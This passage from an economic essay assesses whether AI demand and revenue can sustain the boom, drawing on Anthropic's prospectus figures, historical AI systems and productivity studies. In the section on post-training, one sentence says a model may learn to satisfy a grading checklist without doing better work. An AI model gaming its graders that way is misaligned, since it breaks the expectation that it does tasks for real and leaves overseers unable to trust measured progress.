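Unreliability is the most obvious one. Products built on the same model tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, so a bank, a publisher and a hospital could all discover invented facts in their documents at about the same time. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) lists fabricated outputs among the risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst names keeping users' trust and the models' accuracy as the company's second hurdle, after computing power and energy. Some uses tolerate mistakes much better than others. A programmer can test code by running it, while a lawyer may not learn that a precedent was invented until a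 judge points it out. Unreliability would therefore probably end only some uses.

A loss of trust in one use can spread to uses that had caused no problems. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case from February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute was about a few military and intelligence uses, but the order also covered agencies that wanted help with paperwork. Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its total revenue has grown quickly since then, so the damage has been limited so far.

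Cost could have the same effect, because a finance director who cuts the AI budget will probably cut it for several departments at once. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies, from which Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far.

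A good, cheap rival could take customers from one vendor across all uses at once without reducing demand for AI as a whole. If a free model became good enough for most work, Anthropic could lose customers in every industry while those industries used more AI than before. Serving many uses gives a vendor little protection against this kind of collapse. The makers of Lisp machines failed in roughly this way.

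### Two earlier systems that were also "general"

AI researchers have offered general systems before. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that separated its problem-solving method from the subject of the problem. It used means-ends analysis, which meant comparing the current situation with the goal, picking out a difference, and looking for an operation that would reduce it. If the program could not yet apply that operation, it set a new goal of making the operation possible. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery, so the parent's new goal is to get one.

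In a 1969 book on GPS, George Ernst and Newell described eleven kinds of problem it could handle, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and symbolic integration. For each kind, somebody first had to describe the objects, the allowed operations, and the differences each operation reduced. The problems also had to be small because of the combinatorial explosion.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was a multitask system, but it never became a general-purpose technology because no industry had a use for it. Its progress didn't depend on any one application only because it had none, which left sponsors with no commercial reason to keep paying.

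Expert system shells were closer to today's general-purpose systems. Vendors sold the same inference engine to manufacturers, banks and the military, but having customers in many industries did not make the vendors much safer, because nearly every customer struggled to find people who could write and maintain the rules.

During the bust that followed, narrow systems often did better than general ones. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, on the field's "retreat into specialized subproblems". One such problem was reading handwritten digits. Researchers at Bell Labs had worked on it since the mid-1980s with training data from the U.S. Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. In 1996 the business-machine maker NCR put the resulting system into its check readers. By the early 2000s, iRobot, which Brooks had founded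 with his students, had put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners into homes.

These are the narrow systems people remember, and most narrow expert systems disappeared. Still, unlike GPS, the digit reader had a customer with a large, well-defined need. The general part of both GPS and the shells was also very small, and people had to supply nearly everything else again for each new task.

### Why one training run can improve many tasks

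Most of a language model's ability comes from its general training. During pretraining, the model predicts text about contract law, cooking, chemistry and football, and correcting its errors in one subject adjusts weights that also affect the others. The model therefore practices skills such as grammar and simple arithmetic on every kind of text they help predict.

Haigh recalls that researchers once used the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" to show why it is hard for a program to understand language. Reading "flies" correctly in both requires knowing that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Researchers in the 1970s concluded that a program would need a large store of such knowledge, but their attempts to write it all down failed. A model that learns from text picks up the difference because "fruit flies" appears in sentences about insects and food.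 It can then translate, summarize or answer questions about the sentence, although nobody wrote rules for these tasks.

IBM took an early step toward general-purpose systems. Frederick Jelinek's group there used statistics instead of linguistic rules to recognize speech, and in the late 1980s the company applied the same techniques to machine translation, although each task still needed its own training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 removed much of that requirement in 2020. With the same weights, it could translate, answer trivia questions or unscramble words after seeing a few examples in the user's request.

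General-purpose systems save developers a lot of work. All of DEC's work on XCON's rules served a single job, but when a developer releases a better pretrained model, customers in hundreds of fields can try it the same day. They still have to connect it to their records and test it, and some tasks improve much less than others, but the developer does not have to start again for each field. In this technical sense, progress does not depend on any one application, since the next pretraining run would still make the model better at medicine even if every law firm canceled its subscription.

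Using the same weights in many products spreads improvements across them, but it also makes their failures more likely to have a common cause. A flaw that enters during training can show up in every product built on the model, whereas a wrong rule in XCON affected only DEC.

### Whether gains in mathematics and code carry over

Much recent progress has come from post-training, which is less general than pretraining because it favors mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. If the gains stayed in those fields, a model could keep setting records while becoming only slightly more useful to a nurse or a sales manager. Progress would then depend on a few applications.

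The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using two methods. The model often lost some general abilities when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but it also improved in other fields when it learned by reinforcement learning. This second result favors the optimists, since the leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

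*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) reached a more limited conclusion. The study collected 92,000 checkable problems from six fields and compared training within a field to training across fields. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, when trained on other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables only when trained on those tasks directly. Reinforcement learning may therefore work mostly by drawing out what the model learned in pretraining. If so, gains should spread more easily to subjects with a large public literature, such as medicine, than to a company's own procedures, which hardly appear in the training data.

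Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and almost all the tasks had right answers, so the studies can't settle whether a model that gets better at algebra also gets better at judging a job candidate. More recent models fell short on tasks from METR and Epoch AI that required judgment. But those results measure how good the models are, not how fast they are improving, and a model can get much better at a job before it can do it alone.

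Gains in programming can also improve other work indirectly. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office tasks, reads files and operates other software. Rijo quotes the company's description of a product in which "the underlying code is abstracted away". An agent that writes better programs can reconcile two spreadsheets or rename 500 files more reliably. Much office work is made up of such steps, so programming skill is probably more general than it looks. It helps less with work that is mainly persuading people or deciding what is worth doing.

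Developers are also extending rewards to other fields by having experts or other models grade answers against a checklist. This broadens post-training, but the results can only be as good as the graders, and a model may learn to satisfy the checklist without doing better work.

### How concentrated the revenue is by use

A developer's revenue can depend on one use even when its model has many. Anthropic is the best case because it published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, before its planned initial public offering. Coding is its most important market, but the available figures measure different things.

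| What the figure covers | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages about programming (*How People Use ChatGPT*) | 2025 | 4% |
| Claude chat and Cowork conversations that produce code or other technical work (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | About 17% |
| Claude.ai use for coding (The Decoder) | February 2026 | 35% |
| Claude Code's part of Anthropic's annualized revenue | February 2026 | About 18% |

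The second and third figures differ partly because one counts what a conversation produces and the other counts what it is about. For example, a programmer who asks why a program crashed may get an explanation instead of code. The second figure also leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, where most of the serious coding happens.

The last figure, 18 percent, combines two sources. Claude Code's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the whole company's annualized revenue at $14 billion that month. The 18 percent is a minimum for coding's share because it leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools. It is also an old figure for a company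 growing this fast.

Counting conversations understates coding's share of revenue because customers who build on Claude mostly pay by the token. Anthropic found that a work conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median one, while a conversation asking for an explanation typically uses about a fifth as many as the median, so building an app uses at least 15 times as many tokens as getting an explanation. Programmers also choose more capable models. Opus, one of Anthropic's more expensive lines, handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. Rijo reports that customers' employees who use Claude Enterprise for non-coding work spend less than $75 a month on average.

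PPC Land reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell 18 percent on Claude.ai but rose 14 percent in the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Uses were broadening among people who chat with Claude, while API customers, who pay by the token, were concentrating more on programming.

Uneven revenue weakens the diversification argument considerably. Suppose one of the ten uses brings in half the revenue and the other nine split the rest equally. Even if failures are independent, the chance of losing at least 60 percent of revenue rises from 5 percent to 24 percent, because losing the main use and any two others is now enough. With the shared cause added, the chance is 32 percent. Anthropic has not published coding's exact share, so half is only an illustration.

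Concentration may be temporary. Anthropic noted in the September 2025 edition of its index that new technologies usually start in a few places and a few tasks. Cowork, released in January 2026, is some evidence that the company can repeat its success elsewhere. Anthropic says in its prospectus that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same age. But Anthropic had far more customers by then, and a prospectus is meant to attract investors.

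Lorica gives a good reason to doubt that other users will take up AI the way programmers have. Companies that can produce software more cheaply may want more of it, so programmers can use more AI without running out of work. An insurer that processes claims faster may save money, but it does not get more claims, so its demand for AI is limited. Software developers have also been unusually enthusiastic users. Computer and mathematical jobs account for about 30 percent of Claude's use but only 4 percent of American employment, so most of the remaining growth would have to come from people who are less like Anthropic's present customers.

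Anthropic focuses more on programmers than some of its rivals do. OpenAI earns much of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions, so the industry is more diversified than Anthropic. That helps people who invest in several AI companies, but it would do little to help Anthropic if the market for coding tools collapsed.

### How concentrated the revenue is by customer

Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. In 2025 VentureBeat warned that Anthropic depended heavily on two customers, and that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5 could lead customers to switch quickly. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that the prospectus confirms this dependence, with two unnamed customers each providing 12 percent of revenue in 2025. Any switching to GPT-5 did not stop Anthropic's growth. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer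 provided more than 10 percent of revenue, and the five largest together provided about 25 percent.

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) concludes that customer concentration is not a major issue, and the comparison with the 1980s supports this. Carnegie Group lost 40 percent of its revenue when its defense business ended, while Anthropic would lose less than 10 percent if its largest customer left.

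These figures would be misleading if the largest customers all bought Claude for the same purpose, such as coding, because a change in that market could then affect several of them at once. Customers also share sales channels. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models. A change in one marketplace's terms would affect everyone who buys Claude there.

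Customers can also leave easily. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that many pay by usage and have made no commitment beyond the current year. The Fortune 500 companies paying at least $100,000 a year spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter, according to the same article. Optimists see this as room to grow. It also means that most of these companies could cut their spending without much disruption, as companies did with expert systems that had met their goals.

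### Who pays for general progress

A developer has to pay to train a model before any application can earn money from it. Early in the boom, investors covered most of this cost. That has begun to change at Anthropic. In the quarter to June 2026, its revenue from customers covered the cost of both serving them and training new models, and left an operating profit of $974 million.

Anthropic still gets far more money from investors than from customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the prospectus that the company took in $110.8 billion of financing in the first half of 2026, nearly seven dollars for every dollar of revenue. Most of that money was still in the bank at the end of June, so the company could keep going for some time if investors lost interest. But they invested because they expect some application, or several together, to earn far more than all of Claude's uses earn now.

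Investors in general-purpose models don't have to know in advance which application will succeed. Someone who backed an expert system for configuring computers lost the investment if computer makers didn't want it, while someone who backs Anthropic can be wrong about law and medicine and still profit from accounting. Technical progress doesn't depend on any one application, but the investment will still fail if no application turns out to be large enough to justify it.

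Anthropic also can't easily save money by pausing training until a new market develops. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. Customers move to the newest model within months, so if Anthropic stopped training, many would soon switch to a competitor's.

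## What usage and revenue show

Revenue is one of the main reasons people give for thinking this boom will last. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, accepts that the industry looks like a bubble in some ways, with inflated valuations and companies that exaggerate their use of AI, but argues that substantial revenue sets AI apart from earlier technology bubbles. Expert systems had paying customers too, so the argument depends on how much people use and pay for AI, and on whether they would continue if investors stopped covering part of the cost.

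### Ways of counting use

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People who have tried AI | Anyone who has used it at least once | Includes people who never went back |
| Weekly users | People or accounts active in the past week | One question counts as much as forty hours of work |
| Firms that use or pay for AI | Businesses that report using it or buy it | A firm with one subscription counts as much as one that has reorganized its work |
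| Hours of use | Time people spend working with AI | People estimate their hours from memory, and agents also work unattended |
| Booked revenue | Sales recorded over a past period under accounting rules | Companies record sales through resellers differently, and sales are not profit |
| Annualized revenue | Recent revenue multiplied up to a year | Assumes that the latest month will repeat itself |

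Survey estimates of individual AI use vary with the question asked. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used some form of generative AI in August 2025. Both figures can be right because the second survey came later, left out most retired people and covered every generative AI product.

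Workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues also reported spending 5.7 percent of all work hours using generative AI, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone with a job. ChatGPT's weekly counts also show light use by a very large number of people. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent around 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. That is fewer than four messages a day per user.

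Official figures for businesses look much lower. In 2025, a Census Bureau survey seemed to show that only 12 percent of large American firms used AI and that the share was falling. Azeem (2025) replied in the newsletter *Sunday edition 541* that Paul Kedrosky's breakdown of the results by sector showed rising use in most industries, and that the jagged swings were probably sampling error. The Census Bureau had asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Many more firms would say yes if asked whether they used it for at least one purpose, which is what the 78 percent of organizations quoted by Senator measures.

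Most firms that pay for AI don't pay much. Azeem Azhar, founder of the research group Exponential View, said in an interview (excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*) that the median American company on the payments platform Ramp spent $11 per employee per month on AI, although Ramp's 70,000 businesses are keener on technology than most. At the other extreme, Uber allows up to $1,500 a month for each engineer, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of an Exponential View report. Azhar sees the low median as room for growth, though such a small expense is also easy to cut.

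The number of tokens that models process, which developers often cite, is a poor measure of how much people use AI. Business Engineer puts the worldwide total at more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier. An agent uses about 4.2 million tokens to complete a coding task, compared with around 3,400 for a conversation about code. The total can therefore rise sharply when existing users switch from chatting to agents, even if they get only a little more done.

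Even when adjusted for quality, output figures can't show whether customers have found a use for AI. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent. The second figure counts a fall in the price of a given level of performance as growth in output, which is a reasonable way to measure what the industry produces.

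### Anthropic's income statement

Revenue is harder to inflate than usage, and Anthropic's has been public since October 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company booked $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. An amended filing added the third quarter, and Rijo (2026) gives the exact figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter amounts below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

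| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –13% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. Share-based pay is a real cost to a company's owners, so the ordinary operating result is the stricter test.

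The net loss for the first half was much larger than any of these figures, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 million and lets the lender choose between repayment and a million shares, worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $300, the lender can claim shares worth $300 million, and the company has to record a loss of about $200 million, although it has paid out nothing. Anthropic's loss was large mainly because investors had decided the company was worth far more than before. The charge still matters to existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once lenders exchange their notes.

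Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was just $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Its third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion again consisted mostly of such charges.

The third quarter's operating loss is a better guide to the business. Anthropic blamed it mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. There is less reason to exclude the short-term rentals, because the company needed them to serve its customers.

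Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters but by only $5.4 billion between the second and third. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, one reason is that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took away about $600 million that higher usage would otherwise have brought in. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, so some of that revenue may not last.

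### How $35 billion becomes $81 billion

Headlines usually give annualized revenue, which for Anthropic was about $81 billion on October 31. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, which covers 364 days, and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

Other methods give lower figures. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the nine months to September, according to CNBC figures in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*, and the growth rates there imply about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025. That makes roughly $35 billion in revenue over twelve months, less than half of the $81 billion obtained by annualizing October's pace. All three figures are accurate, but they differ because they are based on different periods.

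A 28-day window also exaggerates short-term changes. By Ehsan's calculation, the annualized figure was about $71 billion at the end of September and rose 14 percent in October. Press reports put it at $65 billion at the end of July, so it grew less in August and September combined than in October. One good month may reflect a new model or the end of the summer holidays. The filing says that nobody outside the company has verified the figure, and it warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

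### OpenAI and the rest of the industry

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so its figures come mostly from press reports. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Adding Anthropic's revenue brings the total to about $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

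The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share the platform passes on. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such platforms. If, hypothetically, they kept a fifth of the price, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's reported revenue by about 10 percent. A difference of that size would not change the general picture, but Anthropic's method makes its lead look bigger than it is.

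Adding up every AI company's revenue would count the same money several times. In an example from Business Engineer, a programmer pays $100 for Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor pays about $60 of that to Anthropic or OpenAI to use its models, and the model company pays about $30 of that to a cloud company. Together the three companies book about $190 in revenue, although the programmer paid only $100.

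Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* (2026) removes this double counting by crediting each company only with the part of a payment that it kept. Its estimates for more than 1,000 companies total $110 billion for the year to June 2026, excluding China, and $175 billion at June's annualized rate. Azhar says that the work is not an audit, since many of the companies are private, but that the team's earlier estimates turned out too low.

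*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach) uses a stricter count. It starts from $123 billion and removes everything that rests on press reports, founders' remarks or outside estimates, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion as of May 2026. This range is best read as a minimum, because it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had published accounts by then. Even the minimum is large, and the money doesn't all go to a couple of companies. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, counted at least ten AI products with more than $1 billion of annualized revenue and fifty with more than $100 million.

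### The scale compared with the 1980s and the early internet

Phillips estimates that the whole AI industry had revenue of about $400 million around 1990. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone booked that much about every two days, or every five or six days after adjusting for inflation. AI revenue was about 0.007 percent of American GDP in 1990. Exponential View puts generative AI revenue at the equivalent of 0.42 percent in mid-2026, roughly 60 times the 1990 share. The information technology sector as a whole comes to 9.4 percent, so AI is still small relative to its industry.

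The internet around 2000 is a closer match in breadth of use. A Commerce Department survey found 44 percent of Americans online in August 2000, about five years after commercial use took off. Generative AI reached 55 percent of working-age Americans less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison favors AI because getting online in the 1990s usually meant buying a computer and a connection, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Azhar estimates that generative AI revenue has grown about three times as fast as revenue from the internet, mobile apps or cloud computing did, and this easier access helps explain why.

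### What forecasters expected

Forecasters in 1986 expected far more AI revenue than vendors ever earned, but most recent forecasters have underestimated it. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

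The two companies count cloud sales differently, which could move that date by a month or two but could not reverse the result. Todd, who was more bullish than most, has good evidence that demand was not simply hype, since hype would have made the forecasts too high. His scoring is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because forecasters who have been too low several times tend to raise their estimates, and investors who trust the new estimates may overspend just as growth slows.

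Ed Zitron, one of the industry's harshest critics, thinks demand is far too small. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) describes an investment frenzy based on "hype, deceit and mythology" and argues that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself. He also wrote that Anthropic had to reach its own projection of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for the computing power it had ordered.

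That projection no longer looks far-fetched. To reach $174 billion from the third quarter's rate of $68 billion, Anthropic would need to grow about 37 percent a year for three years, and it grew by more than that in the third quarter alone. Zitron published his article in June 2026, in the middle of the company's fastest quarter of the year. But he was right that growth would slow, and Anthropic has since promised to spend far more on computing, so $174 billion may no longer be enough. His argument is stronger on the industry's commitments than on demand for its product.

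### Subsidized prices

Some of the demand may exist only because investors subsidize prices. If developers sell below cost, usage will look healthy until they have to charge enough to cover their costs.

Falling costs probably explain most of the drop in token prices, and Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that the drop isn't mainly a growing subsidy. Business Engineer reports that the average price of a million tokens fell from about $17 to about $2 in 18 months. A growing subsidy should have shrunk margins, but Anthropic's adjusted margin improved sharply while prices across the industry were falling fast. Payments from its customers also covered its full operating costs in the second quarter.

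A developer can make a profit overall and still lose money on some customers. A monthly subscription costs the same for someone who asks a few questions as for someone who runs agents all day, and free users pay nothing. Anthropic's accounts also don't show whether OpenAI, which has many more free users to support, is profitable.

How much usage would fall if prices rose is uncertain. According to Business Engineer, each 10 percent price cut has increased usage by 12 to 18 percent. If the same relationship held for price increases, a 10 percent rise would reduce usage by about 11 to 16 percent and total spending by about 2 to 7 percent, which would hurt but hardly amount to a collapse. However, some of the growth in usage came from better models and the arrival of agents rather than from lower prices, so customers may be less sensitive to price than these figures imply.

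### AI companies as one another's customers

Some AI revenue comes from customers that the seller has funded. IDC (2026), a market research firm, calls these deals "circular financing." For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in a developer that then spends it on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of new revenue, even though nobody outside the deal has bought anything.

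This is a serious problem for interpreting the cloud companies' results. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Ehsan points out that it is hard to tell how much of their cloud demand would exist without the investment. The problem matters much less for Anthropic's own revenue, which comes from selling to others. Some of those buyers are AI startups, such as Cursor, that may also be spending investors' money, but they have customers of their own.

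Even with double counting removed, Exponential View's total includes some circular money. Azhar says it counts what developers spend on renting capacity to train models, and much of that money has come from investors. The way the total divides suggests that the amount is large. In the Cursor example, the cloud company keeps $30 of every $100, but hosting companies received 82 percent of the industry's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Business Engineer. *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, by the economist Brad DeLong, puts their share at about three-quarters, or $22.5 billion of $30 billion. Businesses that rent computing power for their own AI projects account for some of the difference, but training must account for a good deal of it. People outside the AI industry therefore pay less for AI than the $175 billion total, though the leading developers'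 own sales show that they must still pay many tens of billions of dollars a year.

### Spending that customers may not renew

DeLong asks whether users pay because they find AI useful now, or because they want to be ready for later models that might be useful. He thinks nobody knows. Spending to get ready for later models could end quickly if people stopped expecting much from the next one.

Anthropic's existing customers have so far increased their spending. Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026. This measure compares current spending by the customers of a year earlier, including any who have since left, with what they spent then. As a group, they were spending about nine times as much, an increase companies rarely make when an experiment has failed.

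But an average weighted by spending can be high even when many small customers leave, and this one covers a year in which nearly every company was under pressure to adopt AI. The number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the same period, so more than nine in ten reached that level within the past year. Few of them have yet had to justify that spending during a recession or a round of budget cuts.

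### The 95 percent figure

*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 study from MIT's NANDA project, reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from AI. It is the most quoted evidence that companies get nothing from AI, but its numbers do not support the usual paraphrase that "95 percent of pilots fail".

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They estimated that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated a custom or task-specific AI tool, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had one in successful use. The other 95 percent includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. About a quarter of the organizations that ran one succeeded.

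The study found much better results for general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which about 40 percent of organizations had put into use. Employees at more than 90 percent of the companies also regularly used personal AI tools for work, which no company would have recorded as a successful project. The study counted a custom tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. It relied on what people said rather than on company accounts, and leaders who attend industry conferences are not a random sample.

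NANDA also had an interest in the answer, because it develops technology for networks of AI agents and the study recommended more capable agents as the remedy for the failures it described. Azeem's newsletter called the method "deeply flawed", which seems fair for the headline number. The finding that most custom projects stall before they change how a company works is more believable, and it fits Gill's findings about expert systems. The interviews also ended in mid-2025, before most of today's spending began.

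### More code, but less extra software

Programming should provide the clearest evidence of benefit, since programmers use AI more than almost anyone and leave a record of their work. Two studies from 2026 show large increases in activity and much smaller ones in finished products.

"AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not mostly broken, but weaker evidence that the company got twice as much value. Developers who know their employer is counting pull requests can split one change into two, and nobody has a reason to reverse a change that works but is pointless.

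Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on software releases and downloads as well as coding. MIT Sloan's account of their work, "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before.

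Some of the extra work may have gone into better releases or unfinished projects. Much of it was probably held up by steps that had not sped up, since someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. The downloads suggest that demand was also a limit, because people don't need more software just because it has become easier to write. Downloads are an imperfect measure, though, since a small program can save its author an hour a week even if nobody else uses it.

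Evidence from the wider economy is similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks but calls the large-scale evidence "early and mixed". Exponential View found that about 70 percent of the benefits large American companies mentioned on earnings calls up to early 2026 concerned lower costs, saved time or more output, while 6 percent concerned higher revenue.

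Some benefits of AI would not appear in company accounts. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab asked people how much they would want to be paid to go without AI tools for a month. Business Engineer reports that the answers implied the tools are worth about $14 billion a month to Americans, compared with about $11 billion of measured revenue. The estimate is rough because people are not very good at pricing things they have never had to give up. But if it is roughly right, weak productivity statistics do not mean that users are wasting their time.

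### Lasting demand and lasting revenue

Broad use is good evidence that demand for AI would survive a financial crash, as internet use did. The Commerce Department found that the share of Americans online rose from 44 percent in August 2000 to 54 percent in September 2001, while technology stocks were collapsing. You and Bye expect AI revenue to keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many people and firms have yet to adopt what already exists. In the expert systems bust, the market turned out to be a small fraction of what investors had paid for. For AI to repeat that, hundreds of millions of people would have to stop using something they now use every week.

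A developer can lose revenue even when demand for its model lasts. Business Engineer reports that developers charged about $30 per million tokens for a GPT-4-level model in 2023, and that the same capability now costs around 10 cents. A developer that still sold only that level of performance would need to sell about 300 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. If it had borrowed money in 2023 expecting to keep charging $30, it would struggle to repay the debt.

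## Whether revenue can pay for the investment

The price of GPT-4-level performance fell so fast that no developer could rely for long on one model to pay off its equipment. Each developer had to keep releasing better models, which meant buying more compute. Scaling could therefore stop even with text, chips and electricity available, if each generation of models earned too little to pay for the next.

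### How the money circulates

The boom depends on a loop:

1. A developer raises money from customers, shareholders and lenders.
2. It spends much of the money on compute, usually by renting data centers that other companies build.
3. The compute goes into research, training better models and answering customers' requests.
4. Better models attract new customers and persuade existing ones to spend more.
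5. Higher revenue, and the expectation of more, help the developer raise a larger sum next time.

A shortage of data or chips would break the third step, and disappointed customers would break the fourth. Even if the technology works and customers like it, the loop can break if competition forces developers to pass most of the benefit to customers through lower prices, or if lenders pull back because of losses elsewhere.

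Timing makes it harder to match investment to revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that his company has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports his view that a developer that orders too little loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans around the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, which it should have about a 90 percent chance of beating.

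Anthropic ordered too little computing power for the third quarter of 2026 and had to rent $5.0 billion of expensive capacity at short notice. Parekh calculates from the prospectus that compute and infrastructure cost $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that the cost rose to 58 cents in the third quarter.

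### What $100 billion of equipment has to earn

Whoever buys the equipment has to recover its price and also pay investors and lenders for the use of their money. The return they require is the cost of capital. If equipment costs P, lasts n years and earns the same amount each year, it must earn

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

a year, where r is the cost of capital. The table applies this to $100 billion of equipment at 10 percent. The margin is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before paying for the equipment.

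| Life of the equipment | Required return per year | Revenue needed at a 50% margin | Revenue needed at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $80 billion | $57 billion |
| 4 years | $32 billion | $63 billion | $45 billion |
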